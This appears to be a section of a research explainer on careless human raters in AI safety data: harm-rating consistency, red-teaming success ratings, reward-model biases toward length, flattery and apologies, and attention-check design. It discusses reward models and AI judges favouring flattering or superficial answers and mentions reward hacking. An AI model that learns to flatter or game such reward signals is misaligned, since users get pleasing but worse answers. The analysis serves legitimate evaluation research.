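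The 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of the pairs, one prompt is worse than the other, so a careful rater could well score them more than 15 points apart. For example, one prompt asks how a named school records and shares its pupils' grades, and the other asks what personal details it holds about them. In 106 of the 240 supposedly inconsistent cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which the paper's own follow-up analysis counts as consistent.

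That follow-up leaves 78 strongly inconsistent cases, or 12% of the total. In 47 of them, the rater's scores for two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the worse one. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, so some of these cases are debatable too.

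The three equivalent pairs make it possible to estimate how much of this could be random clicking.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Raters with a gap of more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

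Someone clicking at random would produce a gap of more than 30 about half the time, regardless of the prompts. Since only 5% of raters had a gap that large for Goldman Sachs, at most about 10% clicked at random on both prompts. If the same share did so on the other two pairs, they would account for about 5 of the 22 to 24 percentage points.

The rest must depend on the content. Raters may have been unsure about borderline requests or responded to details of wording. The first reactor prompt, which mentions "ignoring alarms", averaged 15 points higher than the second, so many people apparently thought it was worse. Inattention may still play a part if people skim technical prompts more than plain ones, but clicking at random regardless of content can't explain the difference between the pairs.

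### Why inconsistent raters gave lower harm scores

The second definition compares a rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each theme with at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the variance of each person's scores and divided it by the variance expected from the same number of that person's scores picked at random. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores within a theme were no more alike than a random selection of their scores. Most people's average ratio was below 1, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

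The 13-point gap in harm scores between the more and less consistent halves of the raters and the correlation of −0.65 are both based on this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that inconsistency biases judgments towards leniency rather than adding neutral noise.

A simpler explanation, which assumes no inconsistency, is that strict raters reach the top of the scale sooner, so their scores for harmful prompts have less room to vary. Suppose two attentive raters score ten prompts, five about weapons and five harmless ones that belong to no theme.

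| | Scores for the weapons prompts | Scores for the harmless prompts | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 40, 55, 70, 85, 100 | All 0 | 0.35 |
| Strict rater | 70, 85, 100, 100, 100 | All 0 | 0.08 |

The strict rater has added 30 points to each weapons prompt, as far as the scale allows. Both raters read everything, and they don't contradict each other about which prompts are worse, yet the lenient rater's ratio is more than four times as high. Dividing by each person's variance corrects for people who use only a narrow part of the scale, but it doesn't remove this effect.

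The ratio also penalises raters who make careful distinctions. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at different levels of harm, so two prompts about self-harm might deserve a 20 and a 90. A rater who notices the difference will have a higher ratio than one who gives a high score to anything that mentions self-harm.

Most of the 13-point gap probably has a cause other than random clicking. The harmless prompts suggest that at most about 13% of ratings were random. If all of these came from the less consistent half, they would make up 26% of its ratings and lower its average by about 5 points, even if attentive raters averaged as much as 70. The figures therefore can't establish that the less consistent raters were inattentive.

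In a statistical model of the ratios, about half of the unexplained variation was between themes and only about a ninth was between raters, so the ratio doesn't identify a stable type of person. Traits such as age, education and political views predicted almost none of the variation in the ratios, so a developer couldn't use them to find inconsistent raters in advance.

### How many harm labels change

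Filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 17 of 150 prompts (11%), according to the appendix of a study by Ghafouri and colleagues. They simulated panels of five raters, counted a score above 50 as harmful, and compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn only from the more consistent half. When they used only the less consistent half instead, the label changed for 11 prompts. The study reports that filtering changes the label for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure appears to combine both comparisons, since the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150.

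Even the 11% figure is hard to apply to other datasets, for several reasons. The filter removed half of the raters, far more than any normal screening would. PluriHarms also contains unusually many borderline prompts, where a small change in the average can flip a label. Removing a random half of the raters would probably have changed some labels too, but the appendix describes no such comparison, the kind of control that Zorowitz and colleagues used in the fishing-game study.

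Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average rating by about 6.6 points, not the claimed 13. The 13-point figure is the difference between the two halves' averages, and because the halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall average by only half that difference.

Which set of labels is better also depends on why the raters differ. If the raters in the less consistent half are lenient but attentive, removing them makes the labels stricter but no more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

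### Judging success in red-teaming

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early large study from Anthropic, the people who wrote the attacks also rated how successful their attacks were. The researchers recognised that such ratings depend on the attack and the rater's background, so they had reviewers rate a random sample of 1,000 attacks. Half were against a model trained with human feedback, and half were against a model that only had instructions in its prompt.

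The reviewers' agreement was "poor to fair". The study measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Careless raters can lower kappa, but kappa also depends heavily on how often attacks succeed, so a low value doesn't by itself show that raters were careless. The table shows what kappa would be if raters gave yes-or-no answers, attentive raters were always right, and careless ones clicked at random.

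| Share of attacks that succeed | 5% careless | 10% careless | 20% careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Researchers commonly describe kappa values between 0.2 and 0.4 as fair agreement. If only 2% of attacks succeed, 10% careless ratings are enough to reduce otherwise perfect agreement to that range. If half succeed, kappa stays well above that range even with 20% careless ratings, so if kappa were only fair, sincere disagreement would have to explain much of the shortfall. Readers can therefore infer little about inattention from a low kappa unless they also know the success rate.

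Letting attackers rate their own attacks adds another risk, because people who write lazy attacks may also rate them carelessly. If real successes are rare, random ratings will make lazy attacks look more successful than they are. The follow-up measured agreement, not attention, so this is also an inference from the arithmetic.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) separated red teaming from rating. At Google DeepMind's request, red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a model, each time trying to make it break a particular safety rule. Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings in writing. If the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

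This arrangement discourages carelessness because writing an explanation takes effort, and the arbitrator may notice if it doesn't fit the conversation. Weidinger and colleagues also paid people for their time, which they describe as a form of quality assurance. Unlike a fixed price per item, hourly pay gives people no reason to rush, although it doesn't ensure that they read the conversations.

But arbitration misses many careless ratings. Suppose an attentive rater is sure that the model kept the rule and gives the lowest rating, while the other rater clicks at random. Half the time, the two ratings will be at least two steps apart and go to an arbitrator. If the attentive rater instead chooses one of the two middle ratings, only a quarter of random clicks will reach an arbitrator. The rest stay in the data unreviewed.

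Weidinger and colleagues found that people from the group under attack said the model had broken the rules on hate speech and stereotypes in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for people from other groups. Random clicking is very unlikely to explain the difference. If random ratings counted as a violation half the time and the groups otherwise agreed, about 75% of the first group's ratings would have to be random to raise its rate from 30% to 45%. Screening out raters who flag more violations than average would risk removing the people the study had recruited for their experience.

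How a study defines a successful attack can matter as much as its raters. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many had taken their criteria from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating them. It then ran eight evaluators, including four prompts for an AI judge, on the same model outputs. The choice of evaluator and cut-off changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked safer. The experiment covered only two models, two types of attack and prompts from one English dataset. But because every evaluator scored the same outputs, it shows that two red-teaming studies can report different success rates even if all their raters are careful.

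## What inattention does to preference data and reward models

The damage that careless raters do to preference data depends on how they choose between answers they haven't read. Choosing at random makes real preferences look weaker. If raters always pick the longer answer, longer answers look better, and a reward model trained on those choices will reward length.

### How choices become rewards

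Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward, *r*, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2.20 gives it 90%. If answer A beats answer B in a share *p* of comparisons, A's reward minus B's is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A developer often has only one rating per pair, so training adjusts the reward model until its rewards make the whole set of choices as probable as possible.

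Suppose a share ε of raters choose between responses A and B by coin flip, and the rest choose A with probability *p*. A is then chosen (1 − ε)*p* + ε/2 of the time. If ε is 20%, a true 90% preference for A appears as 82%, and the inferred reward difference falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Coin flips move every percentage towards 50% but never past it, so A still gets the higher reward.

Raters who choose at random shrink the reward differences for clear preferences more than for weak ones. Suppose 99% of attentive raters prefer a refusal to a bomb recipe, and 60% prefer a friendly greeting to a curt one. The reward differences should be 4.60 and 0.41, but if 20% of all raters choose at random, the reward model learns 2.11 and 0.32. The safety difference is then less than seven times the friendliness difference, when it should be about eleven times as large.

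Inattentive workers make weak preferences harder to detect. If 20% of workers choose at random, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons to detect a weak preference, but enough extra data solves this problem.

### Raters who pick the longer answer

Suppose 20% of raters always choose the longer answer and the rest are indifferent. The longer answer wins 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 60% of the time, so the reward model learns a false reward for length of ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.41. More data makes the estimate of that false reward more precise but doesn't remove it.

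The table shows the reward of the shorter answer minus that of the longer one.

| Attentive raters who prefer the shorter answer | No careless raters | 20% flip a coin | 20% pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.41 |

Raters who habitually pick the longer answer can reverse the preference of attentive raters, which raters who choose at random can't do. If 20% of raters have this habit, the longer answer wins whenever fewer than 62.5% of attentive raters prefer the shorter one. This could matter for safety because a refusal is often shorter than the harmful answer it replaces.

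Always clicking on the left is much easier to deal with. If the developer randomises which answer appears on the left, raters with this habit pick each answer half the time, as if they were choosing at random. Without randomisation, the habit is as harmful as the length habit. If a new model's answers always appeared on the left and 20% of raters always clicked there, the new model would receive a false reward of 0.41 over an equally good old one.

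Randomising sides does not correct for length bias, because an answer is the same length on either side. The developer could compare answers of similar length, or add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula. But the length term would also absorb any reward that longer answers deserve for being more complete.

These calculations are arithmetic, and nobody seems to have measured how many raters of AI outputs choose by length without reading.

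### From a false reward to changed behaviour

In RLHF, the developer tunes an AI system to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting version. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how a false reward affects the system's answers when the tuning works perfectly. If a false reward gives one answer an extra Δ*r* over another, the odds of the system giving that answer rather than the other are multiplied by e^(Δ*r*/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty.

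The false length reward of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 1.5 if λ is 1, and by about 58 if λ is 0.1. Real tuning does not fully reach this ideal, but it can still turn a modest bias among raters into a large change in the model's behaviour.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on how a rater's state, including mood and attention, changes during the work. They suggest that people strained by distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. In their example, a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes those people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, which gives validation a false reward of 0.12.

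Hiring more raters wouldn't remove that shift. If the raters share working conditions, it wouldn't even make the estimates much more precise. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their estimate is only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters.

All of these figures are hypothetical. The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from raters. Its evidence that the work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation rather than preference ranking. Testing whether raters' preferences shift with exposure would require records that only developers and their vendors hold. Even if the test found a shift, it wouldn't show that inattention was the cause, because a distressed rater may read every word.

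### Chatbot rankings

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Visitors come for free access to chatbots and gain nothing by voting carefully.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting with 55,000 real votes on 64 models. They treated the votes as correct, then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of them with random ones. With 10% replaced, one of their three test models rose five places in the ranking, another fell five, and the third did not move.

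Most of this movement is probably chance. Random votes pull all the scores together but don't favour any model, and the model that rose five places with 10% random votes had fallen two places with 5%. Each model had about 1,700 votes on average, which leaves a standard error of about one percentage point in its win rate, enough to reshuffle closely matched models. More votes would reduce the reshuffling, and the site had collected over two million by October 2024.

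Votes that favour a particular model don't average out. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with votes for a test model, each of the three test models rose at least four places in the ranking. They were simulating cheating, but careless voters who always chose the longer answer would similarly favour wordy chatbots, however many people voted.

Zhao and colleagues knew of no research on how visitors to such sites behave, so they couldn't estimate how many vote carelessly. The simulation shows only what would happen if 10% of votes were random.

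### Training on corrupted labels

Researchers usually imitate careless raters by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen pairs, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as a standard protocol. Swapping 10% of pairs is equivalent to having 20% of raters choose at random, since random choices are wrong half the time. These experiments isolate the effect of random errors, so they leave out the shortcuts raters take. They also spread the errors evenly instead of concentrating them in a few people's work.

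Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, after swapping up to half of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive: for a small model, it halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and for a larger one, when about 33% were.

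Those levels correspond to about 33% and 65% of raters choosing at random, far more than the 10% or less that seems likely on a well-screened platform. However, HH-RLHF already contains whatever careless ratings its raters gave, so Wu measured the effect of adding more.

Some changes also did not show up in accuracy. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained without swaps, but new correct answers offset most of the new errors. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30%.

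The Bradley–Terry arithmetic alone wouldn't predict that rise, because random swaps favour neither long nor short answers. Length may be easy to learn even from noisy data, while subtler signs of quality get lost. If so, raters who choose at random could make a reward model favour length even if no rater prefers longer answers.

Wu then tested whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the reward model trained without swaps scored that answer. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less this selection improved the answers. With 50% of labels swapped, it was no better than picking at random. The corrupted model's own scores still kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

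Random errors may affect safety preferences less than other preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models with different shares of random labels and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Overall accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% when a quarter were random, and 75.7% when half were. Accuracy on the safety pairs was 88.5% with a quarter random and 87.8% with half. This is consistent with the fact that a 99% preference still appears as about 75% when half the raters choose at random.

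### Experiments with real raters

A search found no experiment that compared reward models trained with and without ratings from people who failed attention checks, which would be the most direct test of how inattention affects these models. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) says the link between the quality of preference ratings and the performance of the resulting model is unclear.

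*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and the most likely preference for each pair together, then drops likely ties before training. This way, a rater who happened to get ambiguous pairs shouldn't look careless, but a careful rater with unusual tastes might. Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding inconsistent raters before training, which has the same drawback.

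*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that training a reward model on a cleaner subset of HH-RLHF led to better results after RLHF. But it selected pairs rather than raters, so the improvement could have come from removing ambiguous pairs as well as careless ratings.

Ambiguity is probably a larger problem than inattention in HH-RLHF. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the dataset's labels are noisy, and argues that noise in preference data is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. Workers who choose at random pick the wrong label about half the time, so they would have had to supply about 78% of the ratings to cause all of that noise.

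*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with versions that estimate each worker's reliability, using data from outside AI. In one dataset, 4,091 workers judged which of two people looked older, and the true ages were known. The ordinary model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the best alternative ordered 79.2% correctly. In a smaller dataset on the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 68.0% and 70.0%.

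The gap may have been so small for faces because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who answered at random, always chose one side or gave deliberately wrong answers, the ordinary model became much less accurate, while the versions that estimated reliability lost much less accuracy. The results suggest that a few unreliable workers do little harm after screening, but faces have true ages, and AI answers usually have no comparable ground truth.

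### Length, lists and jargon

Reward models often favour features that have little to do with quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

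The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21% for people. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39% of pairs.

The training data don't support the explanation that reward models prefer longer answers because careless raters always picked them, though this could happen in theory. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models and found that, when the answers differed in length, raters had preferred the longer one only about 46% of the time. A large group of raters could have always picked the longer answer only if the other raters clearly favoured shorter ones.

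When only one answer in a training pair used a list, raters chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. If everyone else were indifferent to lists, 31% of raters would have to choose the list every time to produce that figure. A simpler explanation is that attentive people like lists. In the controlled pairs, the reward models chose the list version around 90% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

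The study therefore shows that reward models can exaggerate surface preferences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of inattention. Careful readers may share some of those preferences. Others may arise during training, which Bharadwaj and colleagues think can magnify small imbalances in the data.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, tested this second possibility with artificial cues instead of human raters. In one task, the correct answers in the training data often contained an irrelevant date. Raising the share of training examples with such cues from 10% to 90% often made the models less accurate, but sometimes made no difference or even helped, so a model doesn't always learn the shortcuts in its training data.

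A developer can reduce a surface bias without knowing where it came from. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on extra pairs in which they had made the rejected answer longer, vaguer or more full of jargon. The models then chose the longer version 45% of the time, down from 60%, and lost almost no accuracy on RewardBench.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

Language models don't get bored or rush to finish a batch, so using them as judges seems an obvious remedy for careless ratings. Wu compared people and AI judges on a different kind of failure. Fifty people on Prolific chose between pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for the explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They didn't point out the switch in 91% of these cases.

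Some workers who explained a switched answer were probably not paying attention, but many of the explanations drew on details of that answer, so those workers had read at least part of it. The switch also came after they chose, so their original preferences could still have been careful.

Wu gave 15 language models a similar test by telling them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake. The models could usually see their earlier reply, though, whereas the people saw only the switched answer. When told instead that the other answer was much better, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

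AI judges also respond to surface features when nobody is pressing them. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer. In one test, the answers were identical except that one opened with an apology. A sound judge would declare a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic answer almost every time. The 98% figure for apologies mentioned earlier comes from this test.

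The effect was much smaller when the answers came from different models, as they would in practice. In that case, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. A human panel comparing two evenly matched models would produce a shift that large if 30% of its raters always chose the apology. Swapping the order of the answers had an even larger effect, up to 29 points, but a developer can cancel it by showing each pair in both orders. Making answers wordier without changing their meaning had almost no effect.

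These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, one of the 11, and two newer judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

A judge can agree with human raters and still be unsound. If most safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that looks only for apologies will agree with careful raters most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people weren't necessarily the hardest to mislead.

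Asking the same judge about more pairs doesn't help either, because it will tend to make the same mistake each time. Combining different judges can help, since their biases sometimes point in opposite directions. For example, one of the 11 models, Command R, penalised apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of models were more reliable than single judges, but even the best panels remained sensitive to surface features.

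## How well attention checks work

AI judges have their own biases, so developers who want to know what people think still need to find out which human raters are reading the items. They usually do this by mixing attention checks in with the real items.

### Four kinds of check

An instructed item tells the rater which answer to choose. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024), people scored AI-written explanations from 0 to 10 for how assertive they sounded. One explanation contained a sentence asking the reader to ignore the question and select 6. Someone clicking at random would pass this check about one time in eleven.

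An infrequency item is one that almost every attentive person answers the same way. Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding*, asked workers how accurately statements such as "I eat cement occasionally" and "I can teleport across time and space" described them. Saravanos and colleagues used statements that attentive people agree with, such as "I would rather eat a piece of fruit than a piece of paper".

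In the assertiveness survey, respondents answered multiple-choice questions about what an explanation said straight after the rating, and they couldn't go back to it. The researchers dropped anyone who failed the instructed item or got fewer than four out of five comprehension questions right. Comprehension questions catch people who read only the first line, but they also test memory, and a rater can recognise a bomb recipe as harmful without remembering which ingredient came second.

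The last kind is a planted output with an obvious rating. It works like an infrequency item but has the same format as the rest of the job. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of people's harm ratings for AI-generated images. Each rater also saw a few planted harmless images, such as a picture of a dog made from the prompt "Photo of an Irish dog".

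### Instructed or infrequency items

Zorowitz and colleagues and Sarna and colleagues used infrequency items in their studies of false correlations. The main argument for these items is that they are harder to spot than instructed items. An instructed item looks different from the rest of a questionnaire, so a worker who has seen hundreds of them can obey it and skim the rest, but workers have to read an infrequency item to distinguish it from the questions around it. This matters most on platforms such as MTurk, where, as Brühlmann and colleagues point out, workers know the common checks from experience.

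However, infrequency items are easier to pass by luck. In the Brühlmann trial, workers answered on a five-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate", and they failed the cement question only if they chose one of the top two answers. Someone clicking at random would pass that item 60% of the time, and all three of the trial's infrequency items 22% of the time. The same person would pass an item with instructions to choose a specific one of the five answers only 20% of the time.

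Infrequency items can also miss straightliners, who give the same answer to every statement. A worker who always chose "moderately inaccurate" would deny eating cement and teleporting, and would pass all three infrequency items. The trial also had three instructed items that required different responses, and this worker would fail two of them. Adding statements that attentive people accept, like the one about fruit and paper, would also catch this worker.

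Infrequency items can also exclude people who are reading the questions. The third one in the trial was "I have never used a computer", and someone who does everything on a phone might truthfully agree with it.

The trial reports only the combined number of failures, so it doesn't show which kind of check works better in practice. The arithmetic suggests using both, but if a developer can use only one, infrequency items make more sense for experienced workers, and instructed items for people who have rarely seen an attention check.

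### What a check leaves behind

Sensitivity is the share of careless raters that a check catches, and specificity is the share of attentive raters that it lets through. Suppose 150 of 1,000 raters are careless, and a check has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. It catches 90 careless raters and misses 60. It also rejects about 42 of the 850 attentive raters, which leaves 808. Careless raters then make up 60 of the remaining 868, or about 7%, down from 15% before the check.

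In general, if a share *c* of raters are careless, and the check has sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, the careless share among those who pass is

*c*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)*t*].

If the 60 inattentive workers who passed the check answer like the 90 who failed it, the check roughly halves the error from inattention. With random clicking, a true harm rate of 2% would appear as 9.2% before the check and 5.3% after it. In the paranoia example, the false correlation would weaken from −0.27 to −0.16.

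| Careless before | Sensitivity | Specificity | Careless after | Share of rejected raters who were attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 95% | 2.2% | 61% |
| 15% | 60% | 95% | 6.9% | 32% |
| 15% | 60% | 99% | 6.7% | 9% |
| 15% | 90% | 95% | 1.8% | 24% |
| 40% | 60% | 95% | 21.9% | 11% |

Raising a check's specificity hardly changes how many careless raters remain, but it greatly reduces how many attentive raters' work the developer discards. When few raters are careless, most of those rejected may have been attentive. Attention also varies with age, gender, education and device, and Rettig and Blom (2024) warn that removing inattentive respondents is likely to bias the remaining sample.

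A developer sees only how many raters fail, and can't tell from that how good the check is. In the example where 15% of raters are careless, about 13% fail. A perfect check would also fail 13% if 13% of raters were careless, and no careless raters would remain. A check that caught only 40% of careless raters and passed 98% of attentive ones would fail about 13% if 30% of raters were careless, but about 21% of those who passed would be careless. A report that "13% of raters failed and were excluded" could describe any of these three cases.

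### How many checks to use

A rater who clicks at random has a 1 in 4 chance of passing an instructed item with four options, and a 1 in 16 chance of passing two such items. Two items may still not be enough, because few careless raters click at random from beginning to end. The table gives the chance of passing for raters who read only some items and guess the rest, and for an attentive rater who fails 2% of checks.

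| Rater | Two checks, no errors allowed | Five checks, no errors allowed | Five checks, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 6% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Reads half of the items | 39% | 10% | 38% |
| Reads four fifths of the items | 72% | 44% | 84% |
| Attentive, with rare slips | 96% | 90% | 99.6% |

Requiring raters to pass five out of five attention checks catches most of those who read only half of the items, but it also rejects a tenth of attentive raters. Allowing one error keeps nearly all the attentive raters and catches about as many half-readers as requiring two out of two.

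The table assumes that a skimmer misses items at random. A skimmer who reads the first line of everything would pass any number of checks that can be recognized from the first line. Placing the instruction partway through a text, as in the assertiveness survey, makes the check harder for this person to pass, but it still can't show whether anyone read beyond the instruction.

### How much checks catch in practice

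Few studies have measured how accurately attention checks detect inattention, because researchers seldom know who was really reading. In a Caltech thesis, Li (2022) notes that earlier work lacked this ground truth and so judged checks by indirect measures. For example, *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* reports that people who fail instructed items take less time and more often express no opinion. This shows that the items detect something related to carelessness, but not how many careless people they miss. A search found no study that measured the checks' sensitivity or specificity for people rating AI outputs.

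Two estimates of the sensitivity of attention checks in survey research differ widely. Sarna and colleagues estimated that their four infrequency items caught about 86% of inattentive participants. Kennedy and colleagues found that 84% of the respondents they classed as bogus had passed ordinary attention checks, which implies a sensitivity of only 16%. Much of the gap is probably because the studies were trying to catch different people. Kennedy and colleagues' bogus respondents included people who approved of everything and people who took the survey more than once, and someone can do either while reading well enough to pass a check.

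The AI dataset PluriHarms gives a rough lower bound on specificity, the share of attentive people who pass a check. In PluriHarms, 8 of 108 people failed at least one of three instructed items. Even if all eight had been attentive, and a tenth of the whole group had been careless but passed, the items would have rejected only about 8% of attentive raters, so their specificity was at least 90%.

Different checks often disagree about who is careless. The correlations between passing the logic, honesty and timing checks in the data of Saravanos and colleagues ranged only from 0.13 to 0.31. Checks of the same kind can disagree as well. Olamijuwon (2021), in *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*, found that about 50% of respondents passed the first instructed item and 76% passed the third. If the same people answered both, at least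 a quarter of them failed the first and passed the third, so either their attention came and went or the first item caught people who were reading. (The paper also reports that 59% passed every check, which is impossible if only half of the same people passed the first, so some of its percentages may describe different groups.)

### The harmless checks in DIVE

The quickest way to rate a long series of images for safety is to mark every one as not harmful. An attention check made of harmless images can't detect workers who do this, a problem that ordinary surveys don't have.

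For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues recruited raters on Prolific and gave each about 50 real pairs of prompts and images, plus five planted pairs that were all harmless. Raters scored harm on a five-point scale that began at "Not at all harmful". Someone clicking at random would get all five planted pairs right only once in 3,125 attempts, so the planted pairs were excellent for detecting random clicking. But a rater who chose "Not at all harmful" for every pair would also get all five right.

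Rastogi and colleagues saw this problem and wrote a separate rule for it. They first marked 20 raters as low quality for finishing too few pairs or skipping too many of the planted ones. A program then flagged raters for closer inspection if they met any of these conditions:

- They made a mistake on the planted pairs. (The paper gives the threshold as an accuracy below 1, which presumably means any mistake.)
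- They took less than 20 minutes in total, when the average was 37.
- They wrote fewer than two comments.
- Their answers were highly inconsistent with each other.
- They chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times.

On its own, the last rule would flag many attentive people. Experts trained in safety policy had already judged the same pairs, and a majority of the experts called only 24% of the pairs unsafe. A rater who always agreed with that majority would find 38 of 50 real pairs safe, and would exceed the limit by marking them "Not harmful". The experts had only three options, though, so some pairs they called safe might rate slightly above zero on a five-point scale. The comment rule could also flag attentive people, because most comments were optional.

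These rules therefore depended on reviewers, who read each flagged rater's answers. Reviewers excused a mistake on a planted pair if the rater had chosen "Unsure" or given a sensible explanation. They looked for formulaic answers, nonsensical reasons for calling an image harmful, and images rated in less than 10 to 15 seconds with occasional long pauses. They could also keep a rater who had written useful comments. This review probably raised specificity considerably, but it relied so much on judgment that another team couldn't reproduce the decisions exactly.

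The paper doesn't give the number of raters who failed the review. The team reports recruiting 23 to 25 people in each of 30 demographic groups, 690 to 750 in all, and analysing 637, so it apparently excluded between 8% and 15% of them.

### Planting harmful outputs as well

Adding clearly harmful outputs to the checks would catch raters who mark everything safe, without the need for a rule that also flags lenient raters. The table shows which raters pass each kind of check set, assuming that rating a harmful image at either of the top two points on a five-point scale counts as a pass.

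| What the rater does | Five harmless checks | Five harmful checks | Three harmless and two harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything "not at all harmful" | Always passes | Always fails | Always fails |
| Marks everything "completely harmful" | Always fails | Always passes | Always fails |
| Clicks at random | Passes 0.03% of the time | Passes 1% of the time | Passes 0.1% of the time |

The difficulty is finding outputs that every attentive person considers harmful, but such outputs seem to exist for both images and text. DIVE deliberately concentrated on images that people disagreed about, but the larger collection it came from contained 2,308 pairs that the original submitter and all five experts had called unsafe. In PluriHarms, raters gave three plainly harmful requests an average of 92 out of 100.

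An attention check is also much better if it pairs an innocent prompt with a harmful output. DIVE's raters saw the prompt first and had to click to reveal the image. A rater who never clicked could guess from the words "Photo of an Irish dog" that the image was harmless. Many of the real images were harmful even though their prompts looked innocent, so this rater would pass the checks but misjudge the images that most needed human review. A check for a chatbot might pair a polite question about gardening with a reply whose fourth paragraph explains how to poison a neighbour's dog.

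Harmful checks expose raters to unpleasant material only to test them. One or two per session may be enough, and they don't need to be graphic. If raters can skip upsetting items, as they could in DIVE, a skipped check shouldn't count as a failure.

### Careless respondents who pass

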